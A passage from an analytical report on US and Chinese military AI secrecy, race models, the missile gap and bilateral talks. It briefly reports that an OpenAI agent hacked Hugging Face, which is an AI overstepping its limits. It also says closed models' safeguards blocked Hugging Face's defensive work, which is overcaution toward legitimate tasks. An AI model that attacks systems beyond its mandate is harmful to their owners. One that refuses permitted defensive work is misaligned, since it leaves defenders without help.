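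But if weakness were the main reason for China's secrecy, China should have become more open as it grew stronger. Kardon (2010) predicted this in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*. Zhou (2013), writing from the PLA's Academy of Military Science in *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, made a similar prediction, provided that China also came to trust other countries' intentions. The PLA has become much stronger since then, yet China's government has tightened its restrictions. Zhou could fairly reply that the condition was not met, because trust has collapsed.

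But military weakness can't explain everything the government suppresses. The 2025 rules forbid calls for the army to serve the state rather than the Party, and content that incites veterans to protest, though neither would help an American planner choose a target. Hope thinks the government fears that news of corruption and protests could weaken loyalty to the regime. Secrecy has also grown in areas that have little to do with the military. Victor cites a finding by the Mercator Institute for China Studies that Chinese ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. Xi has blamed the Soviet Union's collapse on a loss of faith in its Communist Party. If he believes this, he has reason to control information however strong the army becomes.

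Hope also suggested that the rules might be preparation for a military operation or another purge, because Beijing had tightened censorship before earlier operations. A purge of the high command reached Zhang Youxia less than a year later. But purges were already under way when the rules came out, so that timing is weak evidence that the rules were preparation for anything.

AI has given China another reason for secrecy. In December 2024 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spies were using public information to track targets precisely and continuously. Hope notes that generative AI makes this kind of collection much easier. Probasco's team, for example, used an OpenAI model to find and translate the PLA's purchasing requests.

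Secrecy can hide a military's weaknesses but also undermine deterrence, since a weapon can't deter enemies who don't know it exists. The Hudson Institute's *Hagel's Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency* describes a compromise in which the Pentagon tries to deter through certainty and the PLA through uncertainty. Under this approach, the PLA would let others see that a weapon exists but leave them to guess how well it works.

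### Why the PLA still publishes tenders

Secrecy also makes it harder for the PLA to buy good software. China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentization, so the PLA has turned to commercial companies, many of which had never sold to it. These companies can't bid for contracts they don't know about. Probasco and colleagues think this is why the PLA's requests were "strikingly explicit" even about sensitive work in space and cyber operations.

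The PLA seems to limit the risk by choosing what to advertise. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, and their collection contained no classified documents. The public record therefore probably overrepresents small, experimental projects and newer suppliers. Someone relying on it alone could conclude that the PLA was only experimenting, when its most advanced programs might be missing from the record.

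### The September 2025 parade

The PLA completely controlled what it displayed at the parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025. The parade marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War and included about 100 types of equipment, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry. Major General Wu Zeke, one of the organizers, said beforehand that all the equipment was made in China and in active service.

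The PLA's parade had a separate group for uncrewed weapons, made up of three formations. Chinese state television said the land vehicles could scout, attack, clear mines and support a squad of soldiers. They could be driven remotely, move independently and maneuver in groups (CGTN, 2025). Another formation included vehicles for cloud computing and "digital intelligence". The naval weapons included the AJX-002, a submarine drone up to 20 meters long that might carry out surveillance, according to the BBC's *What new weapons on show at huge parade say about China's military*.

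A parade lets the PLA show that it has uncrewed weapons without revealing how much they can do by themselves, because the software isn't visible. Foreign analysts could measure the submarine drone and study its shape, but they could not tell whether it can navigate for weeks without contact or recognize an enemy ship. They could learn even less from a truck labeled as a computing vehicle.

Wu's statement that the weapons were in active service suggests that at least some units have them, which a purchasing request cannot establish. But a weapon can be in service with just one small unit that is still learning to use it. The 2025 rules also prohibit Chinese enthusiasts from publishing what they know about a weapon's performance unless the authorities have already released it.

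Chinese officers have acknowledged these limits themselves. After a 2009 parade that featured 52 new weapons systems, Li Daguang of the PLA's National Defense University said "parades are not actual war" and warned against exaggerating China's strength. The defense ministry had called the same parade an important step toward transparency.

The display was probably meant for Americans as well as for the Chinese public. In PBS's *China's military parade reveals new hypersonic missiles, drone submarines and ICBMs*, Nouwens said the new anti-ship missiles were increasingly a signal that the United States should think twice about fighting for Taiwan. The drones could be a similar signal, because a fleet commander who has seen the AJX-002 has to plan for it even if it works badly.

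### What the United States publishes

American officials tell the public much more about what they want from military AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a public memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Pentagon, in which he wrote that "speed wins". He listed seven leading projects, including one to build AI agents that help manage a battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He also ordered officials to require that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their products.

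The Pentagon also has a public rule for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is about as vague as "relevant" in the Chinese white paper. Unlike the white paper, however, the directive also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon does not publish these reviews.

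Congress requires the Pentagon to submit a budget each year with separate entries for thousands of programs, and military leaders answer questions about it in public hearings. China reports its overall military spending to the United Nations, but its legislature does not question commanders in this way. The published American budget still leaves out many details of classified programs, and lawmakers discuss the most sensitive ones in closed sessions.

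Americans have also learned about military AI from a dispute that the government did not choose to make public. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected those limits. Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

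The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that November. A month later, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

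The lawsuits are good evidence of American openness, because a supplier could challenge the military in public and make it defend its reasons before a judge. They are also evidence of pressure on suppliers to keep quiet, because executives at other companies saw what could happen to a company that asked for limits. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

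The Pentagon also explained those deals vaguely, saying the AI would streamline "data synthesis", improve "situational understanding" and help soldiers make decisions. Many of the PLA's purchasing requests give more detail about a specific use of AI.

### Minab and the testing framework

The war with Iran is the most important test of American openness about military AI. According to a November 2026 *Newsweek* article, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though several teams working at once could have spent much longer on each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

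Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon could do much to settle the matter by publishing its findings, but had not done so by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

Amodei, whose company's AI the system reportedly used, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The public therefore does not know how much time American officers have to check an AI recommendation or whether they really check it, and it does not know this about the PLA either.

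The Pentagon may have good reasons to withhold some of the findings, since a full account could reveal how it gathers intelligence. It could still publish three facts that would help an enemy very little: when the information about the school was last updated, who reviewed the target and whether anyone had raised a warning.

The Trump administration has also been secretive about its tests of new AI models. An executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. What officials learn from the framework could be useful to the military, though it is not a military program. The White House also attached a classified annex to its June memorandum on AI in national security.

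American secrecy also makes China harder to study. For decades, the US government translated foreign newspapers, speeches and military writings and let universities use the translations. The CIA ended the main public service in 2013, and the collection has been largely closed to people outside the government since 2016. The government may already have English translations of some of the material about the PLA that scholars cannot access. Morris wants Congress to reopen the collection but does not blame Washington for the PLA's own restrictions.

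### The Chinese reply, and how much of the difference is real

Chinese officers have long argued that American openness is a way of using power. Lu Yin of the PLA's National Defense University said that transparency is "in favor of the strong, as deterrence", and that strong countries use it to bully weaker ones. Major General Luo Yuan said that China practices transparency through exercises and parades, while the United States "practices transparency through wars". Zhou adds that no country is fully open, and cites Edward Snowden's disclosures of secret American surveillance as proof.

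They are partly right. A military that boasts of speed in its AI strategy means to impress rivals as well as inform taxpayers, and the Pentagon has been less willing to explain the Minab strike than to announce new suppliers. But the argument that weaker countries must keep secrets is less convincing. Pacific Forum (2019) compared China's defense white papers up to 2008 with those of other countries in the region, and found China significantly less transparent than Australia, Japan and South Korea, and about as transparent as the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. The comparison is old, and the three more transparent countries can all count on American protection. Still, it shows that countries that are not superpowers can publish useful accounts of their forces.

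The United States discloses more than China about its written rules and budgets. Outsiders can read the American directive on autonomous weapons and follow much of the spending, but they can do neither for China.

The two countries differ most in what people can reveal against their government's wishes. In March 2026 reporters learned that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to probe China's power grids for weaknesses, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to those reports in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). China's defense ministry also used press reports of the Pentagon's demands on AI companies to call for human control of weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). If Zhipu or DeepSeek refused the PLA's terms, a Chinese journalist who reported it could be breaking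 the law, and the world might never hear of it.

The two militaries differ much less in what they publish about using AI in combat. Neither publishes how often its software is wrong or how often officers overrule it. Of the two countries, only the United States has used AI in a major war, so the Pentagon has far more of this evidence to release, and the Minab findings would be a good place to start.

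## How secrecy changes the estimate of a threat

Little is published about how well either military's AI works, so each government has to estimate what the other can do. These estimates can be too low or too high, but officials who know little about a rival have several reasons to assume more danger. A country that arms against an exaggerated threat can create a real one. More openness would often help, though in some conditions it could make a race more dangerous.

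### The security dilemma

Suppose China develops software to help its torpedoes find American submarines, because it fears those submarines. The US Navy can't see that motive, only that its submarines are less safe, so it builds more drones to hunt Chinese ships. China now feels less safe than before it developed the software, and each navy has new evidence that the other is hostile, even if neither government wanted an advantage. This problem, called the security dilemma, arises because no higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to provide for its own safety and guess at the others' intentions.

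The dilemma is generally worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for defense look the same as preparations for attack. AI may create both conditions. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put a country's nuclear deterrent at risk. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to act in a crisis.

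The military value of AI is also hard to measure. Analysts who agree on how many destroyers China has may disagree completely about how much a new targeting model improves them. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Nouwens expects the risk of escalation to grow if the PLA gives AI a large role in command, because outsiders would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it used.

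### How missing information becomes a threat

The classic study of such mistakes is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. According to Morris's summary, Jervis argued that states respond to what they perceive rather than to objective conditions, and that misperceptions can contribute to failed deterrence, escalation and war.

A common error is to treat a worst-case planning assumption as an estimate. Planners sensibly prepare for more than they expect, because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating it may only waste money. Suppose a working Chinese drone swarm would need a good model, reliable data, enough drones and well-trained officers, and that the chance of China having each is one in five. An analyst who assumes China has all four is describing a case with a one in 625 chance, if the four are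 independent. They probably aren't, since an army that is good at one is more likely to be good at the others, but the combined chance would still be well below one in five.

Analysts also tend to assume a rival thinks as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. An American officer who would automate a decision to save time may expect a Chinese officer to do the same, although the Communist Party might worry more about losing control. Mirror-imaging can make people complacent too. Someone who would never let a machine launch nuclear weapons might not have expected the Soviet Union to build its "dead hand" system.

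Secrecy makes it easier to mistake ambition for capability. China's government publishes its goals and hides most of its results, so foreigners assessing the PLA's capabilities often have only statements of its aims. The PLA's purchasing requests, for instance, show only what its units want to acquire.

American officials also discount China's reassurances. They have good reason to give little weight to its promise of human control over weapons, because the promise is easy to make and nobody outside can check it. But boasts are easy to make too, and if analysts believe China's boasts while ignoring its promises, their estimate of the threat can only go up.

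### War games with an imagined China

Morris has taken part in dozens of unclassified war games at RAND and elsewhere, several of them on the "red" team, which represents China. Morris was surprised by how often teammates wanted to escalate early in a conflict. Some proposed attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians, or launching a preemptive nuclear strike on American targets. Morris says such moves contradict China's past behavior and the PLA's textbooks, which describe a more calculated and defensive approach. Morris thinks the players were asking what Americans would do in China's position.

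This is useful evidence because war games influence how planners think about a real crisis. If players learn to expect an early nuclear strike from China, American commanders might prepare to strike sooner. But it is one participant's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of how many players chose to escalate. The textbooks used for comparison are also an uncertain standard, because they are old and Morris calls them guideposts rather than predictors of behavior.

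*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's military, gives the red players some support. It says that the PLA's revised strategy shows "growing confidence and comfort with military escalation", including against the United States. But it also describes PLA writings in which commanders are told to moderate escalation and keep a war short. Comfort with long-range conventional strikes is very different from willingness to start a nuclear war, so Morris is probably right about the most extreme moves. There is weaker evidence that the players were too aggressive in general.

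### A model of racing and restraint

A simple model can show when such errors matter. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2, and restraining alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that its rival races, restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is below 1/3.

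Suppose the true chance that the rival will race is 20 percent, but analysts add a margin for what they can't see and report 40 percent. Their country then races, even though restraint would have been worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8. If the rival makes the same mistake, secrecy has caused a race that neither country wants, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

If restraining alone would be a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/10. A country could sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because it thinks there is a 15 percent chance that its rival will cheat. Better information is very valuable in this case. If the true *p* is 20 percent, the country's best choice without information is to race, which is worth 2.8 on average. If it could find out what the rival was doing before choosing, it would restrain in four cases out of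 five and race in the other, for an average of 3.6.

Information loses its value if racing alone is the best outcome. Changing the 3 in the original table to 5 makes racing better whatever the rival does, so even a perfect spy would not change the decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did.

According to *Against racing to AGI*, people who favor racing see the competition in this last way. That fits the belief in a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that expects to dominate the world by winning has little reason to stop when its rival does. Amodei's position seems closer to the version with −7. He fears what would happen if democracies fell behind, but he also wants governments to develop ways to verify each other's commitments, which would be pointless if racing were always the better choice.

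The critics mostly accept the original table or one more favorable to restraint. Xiao's proposals for exchanges and joint exercises make sense if the two countries would restrain themselves once they trusted each other a little more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing is against a country's own interest. If losing control of AI is dangerous enough, a country could do better by holding back alone than by joining a race. Changing the 0 in the original table to 2.5 has this effect and makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper also argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so *p* partly depends on the country's own choice.

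China's denial that it is in an AI arms race implies that it too would prefer mutual restraint, but a government that planned to race whatever happened would have good reason to make the same denial.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

In that model, information can only help or make no difference. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found instead that the danger can increase when competing teams know more about one another's abilities.

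In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. The disaster is equally bad for everyone, so even a team that badly wants to win has some reason to be careful. How careful it is depends partly on enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it is worth half as much as the team's own success.

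For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Under private knowledge, each team knows only its own capability, and it takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. Strong teams usually win, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. Under public knowledge, the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.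 With low enmity and a small range, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the bottom row shows.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Decisiveness, *m*, measures how strongly a lead in performance affects who wins. If one state's performance is *d* higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.2 gives it a chance of about 55 percent if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

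When the model includes luck, public information has two opposite effects. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing. But they cut back on safety if they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the second effect is stronger when *m* is above about 6, which makes public information more dangerous than private information. Below that, public information is safer, because a state gains little by cutting back on safety if luck may decide the race anyway.

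The paper also covers races in which the loser's carelessness can harm everyone, as it could if both sides test dangerous systems. In these races, both states spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. These races seem closer to the one in AI, because companies in both countries release new models every few months.

These results are compatible with the model of racing and restraint because they are about a different secret. In that model, a country doesn't know whether its rival is racing. In the other two, everyone is racing but may not know how capable the others are. Learning that a rival is keeping an agreement can therefore be helpful, while learning that it is only a month behind can be harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) connects the two problems in a model of AI companies that have slowed down together. If rivals can't see a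 company's progress until it deploys a model, the company can build a lead before they respond. The longer that delay, the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

The United States and China already know that their best public models are only months apart. If a lead in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, as some believe, this is when public knowledge is most dangerous, and publishing more precise comparisons of the two countries' models could make both less careful. If Ding is right that national power depends on slowly spreading a technology through the economy, a lead matters less and such comparisons are much safer to publish. Either way, both countries would benefit from being able to verify any agreement they made to slow down.

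A country that thinks it is behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward unsafe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more hopeful result with a mathematical model. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Governments have more advisers and more to lose than people in an experiment, but the experiment suggests why it is dangerous for a country to believe wrongly that it is losing, as the United States did in the late 1950s.

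### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" was a major political issue until 1961, when American intelligence agencies found that the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles.

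| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Made in December 1957, for mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| Made in February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Air Force, made in 1960, for mid-1961 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, made in 1960, for mid-1961 | about 50 |
| Made in September 1961, for that month | 10–25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The joint estimates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the separate military ones from the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The figure of 500 was for what the Soviets could have, while the February 1960 estimate was for what they probably would have. In an estimate from that period, published by the State Department as *National Intelligence Estimate*, every agency thought a force of more than 200 unlikely, but the Air Force expected a number near the top of the range. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the final count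 as four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviets deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

Analysts had little information because the Soviet Union barred foreigners from most of its territory and the CIA had no well-placed spies in the missile program for most of the decade. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". The analysts supplied figures because military planners needed them, but Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give none and felt they had no choice because the threat was so important.

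The analysts then relied on assumptions where they lacked information. They knew that the Soviets could build many missiles and thought that missiles would be very valuable to them, so they expected a large, steady buildup. Americans would probably have done that with such an opportunity. But the Soviet leaders seem to have decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and to work on better ones.

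Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse by boasting. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The analysts gave much less weight to their failure to find the missiles. According to the CIA's history, they decided a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none.

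The military services' interests also affected their estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat, made the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made much lower ones. Yet even their figure was more than ten times too high, so self-interest can't explain the whole error. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from very similar raw intelligence, which suggests that American assumptions contributed to the error, along with Soviet secrecy.

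Better information ended the dispute. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane combined. As the satellites covered more of the country, suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. But by then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and it went on to build hundreds of ICBMs.

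An overestimate of Chinese military AI could last much longer than the belief in a missile gap did, because satellites cannot show that an army is not using a particular AI model. To show that the Soviets had few missiles, the Americans had to search every place where a missile might be. This was hard, but satellites could do it because an ICBM site is large and stays where it is.

### How the Pentagon words its estimate

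The Pentagon's report on China's military, released in December 2025, is in some ways more careful than the old missile estimates. It gives no figure for how many PLA units use AI or how well the systems work. The Pentagon says China's defense industry is "researching, developing, and delivering" AI to the PLA, but that the PLA is still working out its theory of intelligentized war and was experimenting with AI throughout 2024.

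The Pentagon judges that the AI features Chinese companies advertised in their military products were either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". Many of the uncrewed systems still needed people to steer them, program fixed targets in advance or give them a lot of other instructions. The Pentagon's analysts looked at what was for sale and didn't take the advertising at face value, whereas the CIA had taken Khrushchev's boasts at face value.

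Elsewhere, the Pentagon's language is looser. In the opening summary, the Pentagon says China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI, but doesn't give the rate of development at any two dates. It also says AI companies' links with the military give the PLA "an opportunity" to use recent breakthroughs. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the PLA has used them. The Pentagon thinks the PLA is "almost certainly" working to improve its war games with AI, a confident judgment about effort that doesn't cover whether the work is succeeding.

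The Pentagon's report is more cautious in its body than in its summary. In the body, the Pentagon says that China hides information about its military goals for 2027, and that one of them "likely" requires the PLA to be able to win a conflict at acceptable cost, probably over Taiwan. In the summary, the Pentagon omits these qualifications and presents a goal inferred from limited evidence as an expectation, saying that China "expects to be able to fight and win" such a war before 2028.

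Press coverage can remove more of the caution. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) focuses on the report's passage about large language models, which says that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones and would be useful for cyber operations and military decisions. The article omits the report's judgment that advertised AI features were modest or aspirational. A member of Congress who read only the article would probably be more worried than one who read the whole report.

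The report is also out of date because it mostly describes 2024, before the PLA's known requests for DeepSeek models in 2025. Its judgment that the technology was modest may now be an underestimate.

### What Beijing sees

According to the Pentagon, Chinese officials believe that both American parties are committed to containing China, and PLA writings show "significant anxiety" about American competition. The PLA calls the United States the "strong enemy" and measures its own concepts and capabilities against it. This is an American account, and most of it is not specifically about AI. But it is consistent with what Chinese specialists wrote for one another from 2020 to 2022, when many thought the PLA was behind the US military in AI.

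The US military also adopts commercial AI openly. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform to give commercial AI to millions of its personnel, in December 2025, the same month it warned Congress about Chinese language models. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon planned to add the Grok models from Elon Musk's xAI. Users would also get live information from Musk's social media platform X, which the Pentagon said would give them "a decisive information advantage". A Chinese analyst who used the Pentagon's reasoning could write that American companies were giving their military an opportunity to use the latest breakthroughs, and would have better evidence than the Pentagon has on China, because the Americans announced it themselves.

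China later had more serious things to worry about. It saw the United States use AI to help choose targets in Iran, and its foreign ministry protested at reports that the Pentagon was considering AI tools to probe Chinese power grids. Such protests also help China present itself as the more responsible power, so they are only moderate evidence of what its leaders privately fear.

The PLA can learn how its rival plans to fight more easily than American war gamers can. It trains professional "blue forces" that imitate the US military's equipment, organization, rules and tactics, and it can use published American documents to do so. Those documents also show that the US military prizes speed and wants a lasting advantage in AI, so American openness could reasonably make Chinese officers more worried.

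Chinese officials also have reason to discount American reassurance. In the preface to its report, the Pentagon writes, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." Five months earlier, the White House had called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official is likely to give more weight to the White House's statement, though an American might see no contradiction between the two, because leading in technology is different from dominating a country. American officials likewise give more weight to China's plans to seize the "commanding heights" than to its promises of cooperation.

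The Pentagon's explanation of Chinese behavior is an example of the security dilemma. The Pentagon says Chinese leaders blame American hostility on America's domestic problems and do not consider how their own actions might have caused it. That may well be true, but the Pentagon gives little attention to how its own actions might have contributed to China's fears, and describes American aims as "reasonable".

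### When alarm is justified

Secrecy can also hide a real threat. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before heading for its target. Morris says that the test surprised American intelligence officials, and that the United States also didn't expect China's nuclear buildup to be so fast. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program in closed cities that most maps didn't show. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American officials underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik. Analysts who always assumed that threats were exaggerated would have been wrong in all these cases.

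The analysts of the 1950s were also partly right that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of missiles. How much it shows depends on how likely they were to detect the missiles if they existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China has a secret crash program for military AI, then searches for it and finds nothing. If the search had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real program, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 26 percent. As China closes off more sources, finding nothing becomes less reassuring, so analysts can reasonably remain more worried, but it gives them no reason to be more worried than they were before the search.

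How much a remaining doubt should matter depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In the earlier model, a 26 percent chance that the rival is racing is low enough for restraint if restraining alone is worth 0, but far too high if it is worth −7. People who support racing can therefore accept the critics' whole case that threats are exaggerated and still want to race, because they think being caught unprepared would be much worse than racing unnecessarily. The missile gap doesn't refute them, since it shows only that American analysts were badly wrong about one weapon and that the United States survived the error.

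However, a country can prepare for a hidden threat without racing. The United States could make its submarines quieter, protect its power grids against AI-assisted attacks, and train its forces to fight when their networks fail. These measures would be useful whether China's military AI is strong or weak, and most of them would threaten China less than new weapons would. They would also make restraint less dangerous for the United States if China raced. In the model, if they raised the value of restraining alone from −7 to 0, the United States could tolerate a chance of almost one in three that China was racing, instead of one in ten.

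## What the two governments say in public and what they have agreed

In public, President Trump mostly rejects limits on AI, while President Xi calls for them. Yet their governments have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### The two positions side by side

| Subject | United States | China |
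|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | World-leading AI by 2030, and AI as "an international public good" |
| Global rules | No "globalist scheme" to control AI | Early agreement on common rules, with an important role for the UN |
| Openness | Mostly closed models, but a published military AI strategy | Mostly open models, but tight limits on military information |
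| The rival | China's models are "dangerous", and the United States must stay ahead of them | AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and American warnings are "fearmongering" |
| Military AI | "Speed wins", with humans involved in major military actions | "All relevant weapons systems" under human control, and no arms race |

The two governments disagree most openly about global rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States did not. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

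Trump repeated the point to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the speech with the appeal for shared rules that Altman and Amodei were about to make in the same building. According to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026), Trump also compared warnings about AI safety to those about climate change, which he dismisses too.

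But Trump supports some international measures. A year earlier, in the same hall, he had promised an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. He seems to object to an international body supervising American companies, so he could still accept agreements on particular dangers and deals with one other country.

China's position on openness got unexpected support at the Security Council from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had hacked the company that summer, and Delangue said his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models. Roytburg reports that the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Open models have an advantage for defenders in such cases, though an attacker can use the same model just as easily.

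Each government also explains the other's behavior in a way that flatters itself. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump tends to speak harshly about the race but warmly about Xi.

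Both governments have dismissed warnings from American AI companies. Trump compared the warnings to those about climate, and Beijing called them fearmongering.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. On November 16 that year, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

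Both governments included the sentence about nuclear weapons in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the other's version back to it. The agreement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, because a leader who controls nuclear weapons has little reason to let software decide when to use them. The Pentagon had already made a similar promise in 2022.

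The American promise of 2022 covered all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, while the sentence from Lima covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported that 50 missiles were on their way, a president with ten minutes to respond might believe it and order a strike. This would be consistent with what the two leaders promised in Lima, because a human would have made the decision.

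Even so, the sentence was useful because it showed that China, which had refused to join most other statements on military AI, would accept a narrow promise on a subject where both sides feared the same accident.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The two leaders agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, which calls their exchange on the subject "constructive".

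They agreed on little else about AI. They discussed working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The title slightly overstates the failure, since the meeting led to the September talks.

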